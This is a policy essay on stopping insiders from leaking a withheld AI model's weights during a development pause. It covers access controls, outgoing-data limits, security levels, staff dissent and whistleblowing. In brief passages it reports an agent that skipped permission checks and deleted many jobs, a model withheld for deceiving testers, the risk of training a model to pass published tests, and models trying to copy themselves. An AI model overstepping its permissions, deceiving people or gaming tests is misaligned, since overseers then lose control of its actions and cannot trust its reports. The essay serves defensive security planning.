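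Older and modified versions of a model are easy to overlook when deciding who keeps access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors have each type of access. These types include access to the weights of retired but highly capable models, and to "helpful-only" versions, which developers use for testing and which lack the usual safety filters. Leaking a helpful-only version could be worse than leaking the planned product, because whoever obtained it would not have to train away refusals.

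Partners may also hold copies. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security, including protection against their own insiders. But the break-ins at Fireworks AI exposed customers' unfinished weights, so a company should also ask each partner what it still holds, have it delete whatever is not needed during the pause, and get written confirmation.

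The list of people with access needs the same care. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to Anthropic's models and used the models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. This may be the same incident as the Discord group's use of the model. The contractors did not reach the weights, but the case shows that a developer can act quickly and still not know who has access.

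Software can also have access that its owner has forgotten. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises a case in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but had no monitoring record to confirm it. An access list therefore needs to include agents and automated accounts, with a named person responsible for each.

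### Deciding who needs what

The safest approach is to start from the work that will continue during the pause and give each task the least access it requires. The table shows how a company might do this with the kinds of access RAND describes.

| Work during the pause | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Testing the model's behaviour, or using it to find software flaws | Sending text and reading the answers |
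| Training away the fault that stopped the release | A reviewed training tool that updates the weights without revealing them |
| Studying the model's internal workings | A secure server with a small output allowance, or an isolated room |
| Moving or backing up the model | Permission to copy, which several people grant each time |
| Sales, launch preparation and other products | None |

The arrangements in the first two rows work because people can use a model without possessing it, as customers do through an API. RAND warns that a tool can be unsafe even if it never copies the weights directly, so the security team has to review each tool.

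Research on a model's internal workings is harder to accommodate. RAND notes that popular software for this research gives its users full access to the weights. If a company has not built safer tools before a pause begins, it must either halt the research or leave a group of people able to copy the model. But if the company withheld the model for deceptive behaviour, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-6.1 Astra, this research may be one of the best ways to find out what went wrong.

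An isolated room is probably the best temporary solution. Researchers there can run any code on the weights, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry storage devices in or out. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, though costly and hard to expand. Meanwhile, engineers can build tools that let more researchers work from their desks. Anthropic said in October 2024 that it planned to give researchers such tools without giving them direct access to the weights.

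Filling the remaining places by task is better than giving them to researchers who support the pause. Selecting for support would teach everyone else to hide their opinions, and it would leave the study of the model to people who already agree with the company.

A company can also restrict the weights without restricting what staff know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect the research methods behind AI models. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so protecting them interferes with daily work much more than protecting weights does. During a pause, a company can lock down the weights and still show staff the test results that led to the pause.

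### Requiring two people

Once the company has cut the list of people with access, it can ensure that nobody still on it can copy the model without a second person's help, since two willing leakers are much rarer than one.

Anthropic described its version of this rule in May 2025. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

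RAND recommends a stricter rule for full copies of the weights: several people must approve each one, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and the copy must stay within the access controls. Two people must also approve any change to the software that protects the weights. At a higher level of security, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before such a change takes effect, so others have time to notice and block it.

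The second person needs enough time and knowledge to refuse. It helps if they come from another team, can see where the copy will go, and do not depend on the requester for promotion. The rule also has to bind executives, who may be under more pressure than anyone to end a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate top-level research, the whole industry have internal controls that even a chief executive cannot get around.

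### Limiting outgoing data

Model weights are unusual among secrets because they are so large. A damaging document may fit on one page, but a one-terabyte model takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits a second, a common speed for home broadband. If a company limits how fast data can leave its secure servers, the transfer can take months or years.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
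|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | About 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | About 93 days |
| 1 gigabyte a month (RAND's example allowance for a researcher) | About 83 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND's example for a secure server) | About 285 years |

These times are too optimistic, because a compressed copy may work nearly as well as the full model. RAND advises companies to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its actual size. Copying it at 1 megabit a second would then take about nine days instead of 93. Copying it within one researcher's monthly allowance would still take more than eight years.

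The company also has to limit the total amount of data that leaves, not just each person's share. RAND suggests, as one example, that no more than 1% of the size of the weights should leave in a year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. But it also suggests allowances of 1 gigabyte a month for perhaps 50 accounts, which add up to 600 gigabytes a year, so a company with a model that size couldn't use both figures.

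RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them an excellent safeguard with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A pause should reduce the disruption, because a withheld model has few or no customers. Even a limit of 1 megabit a second would allow about 125,000 characters of text each second, far more than a team of testers could read. Researchers who need to export large files of measurements would be more affected, but they could analyse those files inside the secure system instead.

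When Anthropic introduced its own limits on network traffic in 2025, it called them preliminary. It expected the limits to eventually be low enough that removing weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. Slowing a transfer helps only if someone is watching for it, and limits on network traffic do not stop a person from walking out with a drive, so the company also needs physical security.

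### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report also set out five security levels (SLs), which developers have since used to describe their own goals. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom the system should usually stop | Does it cover insiders? |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | No |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Yes |
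| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers | Yes, with stricter vetting |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Yes, with constant supervision of anyone near the weights |

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. At SL3, RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 work with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 copy them. Nobody would have permanent access. The limit of 20 matters most for preventing a leak, because the other two groups can't easily remove the weights.

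The numbers are expert opinion rather than a scientific finding. RAND based its recommendations mainly on interviews with about 30 experts, who disagreed in particular about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Tools that stop researchers from extracting the weights make this disagreement less important, because each researcher with access then adds much less risk.

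RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and some of the protections it recommended for the higher levels are still priorities for development. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank the most important work in AI security, hardware that protects weights while a model is running came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing them came eighth. A company that begins a pause now will therefore have to rely heavily on access rules.

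### Which insiders the companies leave out

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its AI Safety Level 3 standard, first applied in May 2025, promises strong protection against most attempts to steal weights, including attempts by "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights. The standard does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it temporarily.

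The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because it covers any engineer who is allowed to request two hours on one of these systems, however little they know about security. The standard therefore excludes nearly everyone at the company who could leak a model using their own authorised access. Anthropic still applies controls to these people, including a two-person rule aimed specifically at them, but it does not promise that the controls would stop them.

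The exception used to be narrower. Until May 14, 2025, it explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy. Anthropic called the change a minor revision and activated the standard the same month.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, says that defence against sophisticated insiders needs investment "beyond what we've currently achieved". The post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company's August report kept the exclusion and added that no frontier developer meets that standard. The post also lists ten controls, including two-person approval, limits on outgoing data and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic has redacted caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work.

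Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a much higher goal for the whole industry. Once models can automate the work of top research teams, even a malicious insider with the greatest possible access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this goal alone, but it plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, including worrying behaviour by staff.

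OpenAI's published wording is broader and less detailed. Delaney and colleagues quote its *Preparedness Framework* as requiring safeguards that are robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external". This covers all insiders but does not show whether OpenAI could stop one. OpenAI's stricter rules for Astra in August 2026 included encrypting the weights, but it has not said how many people could still access them.

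Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 uses RAND's security levels. It recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, so Google could meet this recommendation for a model withheld because of its hacking ability without protecting the model from staff. Google may do more in practice.

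European rules go further on paper. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all three companies have signed, requires protection against insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves. Delaney and colleagues want companies to send regulators the details of these protections in confidence, because a public account could help a malicious insider. That is sensible, but the public will have to trust regulators to check the protections.

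### What the NSA changed after Snowden

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced a similar problem in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator, gave journalists a huge collection of secret files. System administrators run an organisation's computers, so they often have access to many files they don't need to read.

NSA director Keith Alexander announced a two-person rule for system administrators in June 2013. In August he said the agency planned to replace about 90% of its roughly 1,000 system administrators with automated systems. He was trying to reduce both the number of people who could take files and what each could do alone, and a company would have the same aims during a pause.

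In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not fully carried out its two-person controls or effectively reduced the number of people with special privileges. Officials had counted those people in a spreadsheet they no longer had, so nobody could check how far the number had fallen. An AI company can avoid this problem by saving a dated copy of its access list before it removes anyone.

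Later cases showed other limits of the reforms. Harold Martin, another contractor, took home an enormous amount of secret material over about two decades and did not stop until his arrest in August 2016, three years after the reforms began. Investigators did not show that he had passed it on. In 2017 Reality Winner, also a contractor, printed a single classified report and mailed it to a news website. She had ordinary access to the report, so a rule for administrators did not apply to her.

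A company can expect somewhat better results with weights, because nobody can print a model on a few sheets of paper and a developer has far fewer files to protect than an intelligence agency. But Martin's case shows that tighter rules do nothing about copies someone has already taken, so a company should try to have its controls in place well before it has a model to withhold.

### Whether monitoring makes people break more rules

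Access rules usually come with monitoring, and some evidence suggests that monitoring can backfire. In *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) first surveyed more than 100 US employees. Monitored employees were more likely to report breaking rules, for example by taking unapproved breaks or stealing office supplies. The survey does not prove that monitoring caused the misconduct, because employers may monitor staff more closely where misconduct is already common.

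The researchers therefore ran an experiment with about 200 other employees. They gave everyone tasks and an opportunity to cheat, but told only half that they were under electronic surveillance. The monitored half cheated more. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less responsible for their own conduct when they feel watched. The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly.

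Other research suggests that the average effect is small. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of only 0.09 between electronic monitoring and harmful behaviour at work, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Monitoring also deters some people. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues describe an experiment at a company whose callers asked the public for donations. Callers earned more for reporting more pledges, so they had a reason to invent some. The company secretly varied how many false pledges it caught and reported back. Some callers cheated more when they seemed less likely to be caught, but many did not.

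None of these people had access to anything like a dangerous model, and stealing office supplies is very different from publishing one. The research is still a reason to monitor access to the weights closely while keeping other monitoring of staff light. A company can log every attempt to read or copy the files without recording keystrokes or reading private messages. RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, partly to deter misuse. Secret monitoring would lose that benefit and could cause lasting anger if staff discovered it.

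### Removing access without accusing anyone

The company also has to decide how much notice to give staff before removing their access. A week's notice is polite, but an angry employee would still have access during that week. Removing access without notice avoids this risk but can look like an accusation, especially if the people who lose access are known to oppose the pause.

The best solution is to make access temporary long before any pause. If every permission expires after a day or a week, the company only has to stop renewing those that the remaining work does not need. This singles nobody out, and staff will already be used to asking for access. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it reduced standing access in spring 2026.

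If a company still gives staff permanent access to the weights, it should probably remove everyone's access at once and explain why within the hour. It can briefly say that the model is dangerous, list the tasks that will continue, and say that only people doing them will keep access. Staff are more likely to believe this if executives and the pause's strongest supporters lose access on the same day. The company should also publish the criteria internally and name someone who can quickly correct mistakes, since a researcher locked out of urgent safety work has a legitimate complaint.

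Some people who need access will lose it. If repairs stall because only three people are allowed to work on the model, the pause will last longer and more staff will resent it. The company can review the access list about every two weeks, restoring access where work has stopped and removing it where nobody has used it.

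## Running a pause that dissenting staff will accept

After a company reduces the number of people who can copy a withheld model, some of those who still can may think the pause is a mistake. The company cannot persuade all of them, but people often comply with decisions they disagree with. Research on why comes mostly from policing and ordinary workplaces, so it is only indirect evidence for an AI pause.

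### Why people obey rules they dislike

People may obey a rule because they fear sanctions, because they agree with it, or because they see it as legitimate, meaning they believe its makers had the right to decide and should be obeyed. Staff who oppose a pause won't comply out of agreement, and fear is weaker when people expect to stay anonymous, as whoever leaked LLaMA has so far. Their compliance therefore depends largely on whether they see the decision as legitimate.

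Tom Tyler, an American psychologist, compared these reasons in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke six laws, including those against speeding, shoplifting and drunk driving. He also asked how likely they thought they were to get caught, whether they thought each offence was wrong, and whether they felt obliged to obey the law in general. Personal morality predicted compliance best, and legitimacy predicted it better than the expected chance of punishment did.

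Tyler then looked at why people saw the police and courts as legitimate. Among those who had recently dealt with either, procedural fairness (how fairly officials reached and applied a decision) mattered more than getting the result they wanted. People thought a procedure was fair if officials listened to them, applied the rules consistently, treated them politely and seemed to be trying to do the right thing.

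### Whether this applies to employees

In *Can Businesses Effectively Regulate Employee Conduct?* (2005), Tyler and Steven Blader surveyed 540 corporate bankers and a varied group of 4,430 American employees. Expected rewards and punishments had some effect on whether people followed company rules, but less than whether they thought the rules were legitimate and in line with their own values. Employees who felt the company treated its staff fairly were more likely to see the rules that way.

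*Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt and colleagues, 2001) combined 183 studies of fairness at work and found a moderate correlation, about −0.3, between procedural fairness and negative reactions such as theft. Fairness therefore statistically explains about 9% of the variation in those reactions. It may matter more during a pause, among staff who oppose it. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 samples and found that fair procedures matter most when people dislike the outcome.

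Much of this evidence is self-reported. People may not admit to breaking rules, and those who like their employer may both call it fair and claim to behave well. In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2017) reviewed the research on policing and concluded that it had not shown that fairer treatment causes people to obey the law.

For *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990), Jerald Greenberg measured actual theft at a manufacturer that cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one plant, managers held a long meeting, explained the reasons in detail and expressed regret. At the other, they announced the cut briefly and explained little. Theft rose at both plants, but considerably more at the second. With only one plant in each condition, something else about the plants could account for the difference. Still, the case closely resembles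 that of a company that imposes a loss on its staff and has to choose how to explain it.

None of these studies measured anything as rare or as serious as publishing a dangerous model. A fair procedure could make 990 of 1,000 insiders more willing to comply and have no effect on the few who might leak.

Research by the psychologist Linda Skitka suggests that fair treatment may not win over staff with strong moral convictions. People who see an issue as a matter of right and wrong tend to judge a procedure by whether it produced the outcome they wanted. Skitka and Mullen (2002) found this in Americans' reactions to the case of Elián González, a Cuban boy whom US agents seized from relatives in Miami to return him to his father. Someone who thinks it immoral to keep powerful AI from the public might react the same way to a pause. Fair treatment is more likely to work on people who are angry,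 poorly informed or undecided, so the company still needs strict access rules to guard against those it does not persuade.

### What AI staff think about slowing down

The largest public record of staff opinion is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of several AI companies published on July 28, 2026. It later reached 1,324 signatures, according to Willison. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but it does not ask for an immediate pause. A policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

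The blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, gives a rough count from the first evening, using LinkedIn for the number of employees.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

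These figures do not measure how many staff disagree. The other 96% could include people who never saw the statement, agreed with it but dislike petitions, or strongly opposed it. The list of signatures would look the same even if 260 of these employees were furious at the idea of any slowdown.

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could sign the statement without defying their employers, because both companies endorsed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, as Axios reported. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatures were anonymous in the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Staff who oppose a pause that their employer has already announced have more reason to hide their views, so a manager who hears no objections should not assume that there are none.

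The comments on the list show how much even the signatories disagreed. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. His colleague Dylan Moore wanted the United States to avoid slowing down while its competitors advanced. Brandon Houghton, also of OpenAI, warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced abilities into private systems that only a few people could use. A dissenter could make much the same complaint about a withheld model.

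No public report appears to identify an employee who opposed the 2026 pauses. Most of the visible pressure came from staff who wanted their companies to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause. A pause may therefore keep some staff while driving others away.

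At a company-wide meeting in September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other laboratories, but that some might refuse (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, summarising a Bloomberg report). Such an agreement could also face antitrust challenges, according to the Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. His remarks do not show how many employees agreed.

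OpenAI staff have also put pressure on a leader by criticising his conduct, though some internal messages about the dispute reached the press. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress, and the fund said they would give the same amount again. Some employees criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. In June 2026 Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

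*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff with this retreat, though a rival fund said outside pressure also played a part. The dispute was about political donations, not a pause, but employees who have seen an open complaint succeed have less reason to believe that only drastic action will work.

### OpenAI's staff revolt of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. One signer, Ilya Sutskever, was a board member who had helped remove Altman. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left.

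The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but most of the staff did not accept how it used that power. It gave them no warning and no example of what Altman had done wrong. The risk to a planned sale of employees' shares also contributed to the revolt, as did Microsoft's offer, which made it easy to leave.

An outside review later concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development, so the staff were not revolting against a pause. But a board that withheld a valuable model without giving its reasons could face a similar revolt, especially if a rival offered everyone a job.

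Nobody is known to have leaked a model during those five days, although nearly the whole company opposed the board. This is only mildly reassuring, because staff had a lawful way to win, and publishing the weights would have hurt the company they were trying to save.

### The DNA moratorium and the insulin laboratory

The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–75 had much wider support. Paul Berg and ten other scientists proposed it in a public letter in July 1974. They explained what they feared, admitted the danger was uncertain, and asked researchers to put off only certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who disagreed knew roughly when the halt would be reconsidered.

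The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments held even though some scientists thought it unnecessary. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for it, argued at the Asilomar conference for ending it.

A breach came later, after the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had replaced the voluntary halt with detailed rules. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing a group at Harvard to copy the gene for insulin. They carried the gene into bacteria on a loop of DNA that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH itself had not yet certified. They said they had misunderstood the rules, and that they destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The journal *Science* revealed the breach that September, and a Senate committee questioned the scientists about it.

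This was not a protest and did no known harm, but the circumstances could easily recur near the end of an AI pause, when a rival is close and permission seems only weeks away. An engineer who hears that a committee has approved a restart may not realise that someone else still has to authorise it. The company should tell staff that nobody may restart work until a named person has confirmed it in writing.

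### Six steps and their costs

The two precedents and the research on fairness suggest six steps for a company about to pause, though nobody has tested them in an AI pause.

| Step | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the reason and evidence internally | Some details may reach rivals or attackers | Staff trade theories about the "real" reason, such as a shortage of chips |
| Hear objections before the final decision | About a week's delay and a lot of managers' time | Nobody objects, or no objection ever changes anything |
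| Fix review dates and conditions for resuming | Less freedom to change course | A review date passes without a decision |
| Apply the rule to executives | Lost demonstrations to investors and customers | Somebody discovers an exception |
| Invite outside checking | Fees, several weeks' work and possibly awkward findings | The checkers cannot see what they ask for or report what they find |
| Report what rivals do | A few hours a week, and some news will help the pause's opponents | Staff learn of a rival's release from the press and ask why nobody told them |

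### Explaining the decision and hearing objections

The company should announce a temporary hold, restrict access the same day, and promise a final decision in about a week. This lets it consult staff without giving a potential leaker a week's notice. Executives must be willing to change their minds during that week, or staff will see the consultation as insincere.

The explanation should cover what the model did in tests, how reliable those tests are, and the best arguments against pausing. OpenAI's public statement of August 18 is a useful example. It described the events behind the pause and what was still on hold, admitted "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

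Team leaders should hear the reasons for a pause before other staff do, and have time to argue about them, because most staff will take their questions to their team leader. In an experiment in Scotland, traffic police followed instructions meant to make roadside checks feel fairer, but drivers' trust in the police fell. MacQueen and Bradford later found that some officers had resented the way their managers imposed the experiment. A team leader who resents the way a pause was imposed will probably not explain it convincingly.

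The company also has to address the suspicion that the pause is really a commercial move. Siddiqui reported that in September OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computers. OpenAI had recently slowed some training, and a cynical employee might have suspected it of doing so to free chips for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some staff might have thought that talk of safety was meant for investors.

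There is no good evidence for either suspicion. A company can make both less plausible by telling staff what it is doing with the idle chips and how much revenue it expects to lose. Exact figures would be useful to competitors if they leaked, but approximate ones would probably be enough for staff.

Asking for objections and then ignoring them may cause more anger than never asking. The company can publish a written reply to each serious objection and say which objections changed the plan. A respected opponent of the pause could help choose which ones to answer, so that managers do not answer only the weak ones.

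People will keep their objections to themselves if they think they could be fired for voicing them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three denied leaking to the press and wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues "afraid to speak". They had wanted more safety checks, but staff who oppose a pause could also conclude from the dismissals that speaking up is risky.

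Public information does not make clear whose account is right. An employer often cannot publish the details of a dismissal, but it can ask someone independent to check whether the employee's opinions played any part and tell staff the answer.

An anonymous survey can reach staff who are still afraid to speak openly. For a sensitive question, such as whether an employee would be justified in defying the pause, the company can use randomised response, in which each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether a particular person said "yes" because of the coin or because they believe it.

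Suppose 540 of 1,000 people answer "yes". About 500 of them did so because of the coin. The other 40 came from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, so about 8% of the staff think defiance would be justified. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points. By repeating the survey, the company can detect a large rise in dissent, but not two or three potential leakers.

### Setting dates and conditions

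People who disagree with a pause may find it easier to wait if they know when the company will reconsider it. OpenAI may have told its staff more, but its public condition for ending the September pause, confidence in "additional safeguards", would not have told an engineer when the pause would end or how to help end it. For a model withheld because it deceives people, a company could set conditions such as these:

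- Executives will review the pause in six weeks, and every six weeks after that.
- Work will resume if the model deceives testers in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.
- An outside tester must get the same result with different tests.
- If a rival releases a model with similar abilities, executives will hold a review within a week.

To be 95% confident that the true rate of deception is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent trials with no deception. If they run only 100 trials and see none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

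When the conditions for ending a pause are clear, a team that wants it to end may train the model to pass the published tests without fixing the underlying fault, so the company should keep some tests secret from that team. It should also not promise a release date, because if the model is still failing its tests on that date, executives would have to either break the promise or release the model anyway.

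Staff will trust the conditions less if the company has abandoned earlier ones. Anthropic once committed to pausing training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company may have good reasons to change a condition, but it should announce the change and the reasons well before the next review. Otherwise, it may seem to be changing the condition because the model is about to meet or fail it.

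### Binding executives and inviting outsiders

Executives should lose access to the withheld model on the same terms as everyone else. They should not use it privately or show it to investors, and any who need it for the remaining work should apply in the usual way. They should also not sell shares before other staff know about the pause. A single exception could convince people that the danger is not real.

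Staff may not accept that an executive's private conduct is separate from the company's. Brockman said he made his political donation in a personal capacity, but employees still saw it as an attempt by the company's leadership to influence regulation.

Outside checkers can tell staff whether the evidence supports the pause, and they can do this without holding the weights. Before they start, the company should agree with them in writing on what they may see and on their right to report their conclusions to staff, even if they think the pause is unnecessary. Otherwise a dissenter will reasonably suspect that the company would have suppressed an unwelcome finding.

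The relationship with outside auditors also needs protection. OpenAI had asked METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to audit the Hugging Face incident. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed employees, was METR's technical contact. He said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI's own account did not link the dismissals to METR. The three dismissed employees feared that the company might use the affair to limit outside auditors' access. If something similar happened during a pause, staff might stop trusting the audit even if the auditors did their work well.

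Lobbying can also undermine trust. Alex Bores, a New York state politician, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reported that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that opposes such laws should explain to staff why it still wants outside checks on its pause.

### Reporting what rivals do

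Staff will compare their company with its rivals whether or not executives mention those rivals. In August 2026 Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. Days later OpenAI announced it had paused some of its work. An OpenAI engineer could have concluded that OpenAI was being more careful, that Anthropic had better safeguards, or that the pause was unnecessary. OpenAI's executives needed to explain which of these they believed and why.

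A short weekly note can list rivals' releases, pauses and test results, including news that weakens the case for the pause. It should use public information, because asking competitors about their plans could break antitrust law. It should also cover whether a rival's new model has the ability that worried the company.

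## Whistleblowing compared with leaking weights

Some staff will still oppose the pause after the company has consulted them, and may want to take their objection outside the company. Several laws protect people who report to a regulator in some circumstances, but none of those discussed below protects anyone who publishes the weights. These laws also do little for someone who complains that the company is too careful, so a company that wants such people to object lawfully will mostly have to provide its own ways for them to do so.

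### What each act gives away

| | Whistleblowing | Leaking weights |
|---|---|---|
| What others receive | Evidence about the model or the company's conduct | The model |
| Who receives it | A person or body the whistleblower chooses | Anyone who downloads it, including criminals |
| Can the insider limit it? | Yes, by leaving out dangerous details | Very little; even a compressed copy is useful |
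| Can anyone undo it? | Partly; a whistleblower can correct a mistake, but people will remember a secret | No |
| Does it help hold the company to account? | Often, because documents show what managers knew and did | Seldom, because weights contain no record of decisions |

The last row matters most to an insider who sees a leak as a way to expose the company. Outsiders who run a leaked model can learn what it can do, but not which test results the executives saw or whether they had a commercial motive for the pause. Memos, test reports and access logs are much better evidence of both, and are small enough to email.

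An insider might fear that the company would show a regulator a tamer model instead of the real one. To guard against this, the insider could give the regulator a hash of the withheld model's files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same hash. It reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the regulator could use it to check whether the files the company produces match. A mismatch would not prove bad faith, because saving the same model in another format also changes the hash, but the regulator could ask the company to explain it.

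### The usual ethical tests

The American philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known tests of whistleblowing in the 1980s. In his view, employees may go public if their company threatens the public with serious harm, they have reported it to their superior, and they have tried the other internal routes, up to the board. They have a duty to go public if they also have documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that doing so will prevent the harm. Later writers on leaks of government secrets add that people should disclose no more than necessary.

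A leak of weights could meet De George's test of serious harm. He had in mind products that injure people, but a pause can also lead to deaths if the withheld model would have found a treatment or repaired a hospital's software.

A bigger problem is that justifying a leak requires evidence of both how the model could help people and what criminals would do with it. An insider may have excellent evidence of the benefits to patients or programmers, but the colleagues who tested for criminal misuse are usually the ones who recommended the pause.

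Whether an insider has exhausted internal channels depends partly on how the company responds. An insider whose managers ignored three memos can fairly claim to have done so, but one who has been promised a review in four weeks still has a channel open. Critics of De George reply that whistleblowers can't always wait, which is true when a product is already killing people. That argument is harder to make about a pause, where the danger is usually that a benefit will arrive late.

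Leaking weights nearly always fails the test of disclosing no more than necessary. For example, an insider who believes that managers exaggerated the danger could show this with a few pages of test results, and publishing the weights as well would add very little proof.

A leak does well on De George's last test because it would end the pause. But the leaker takes the decision away from everyone else, whereas a whistleblower gives other people reasons to change it.

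### A hidden model used against the public

The case for an exception is strongest when a company says it has withheld a model for safety while its leaders secretly use it against the public, for example by breaking into critics' accounts or trying to swing an election. The harm is then serious and already happening, and staff who report it internally would be reporting to the people responsible.

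Publishing the weights might help prove the abuse or defend against it. The weights are weaker proof than the logs, which record who ran the model and on whom. The argument from defence is better, because researchers who had the model could learn to recognise its messages or find the software flaws it exploits. But a cybersecurity agency or a small group of trusted researchers could do this work, and an insider who gave the weights only to them would create far less danger, though this might well still be illegal. If the insider's own government were involved in the abuse, the insider could approach researchers or an agency in another country.

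A public leak would be justified only if no smaller disclosure could stop the abuse and the public would be safer with everyone holding the model than with the abuser alone holding it. Leaking a hacking model would almost certainly fail this test, because any criminal could then use it and the company would still have its copy. Leaking a surveillance model that identified anonymous writers from their style might pass, since people could use it to learn how to disguise their writing, though stalkers could use it too.

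An insider who merely thinks a sincere pause is mistaken is a long way from this case.

### The "right to warn" letter

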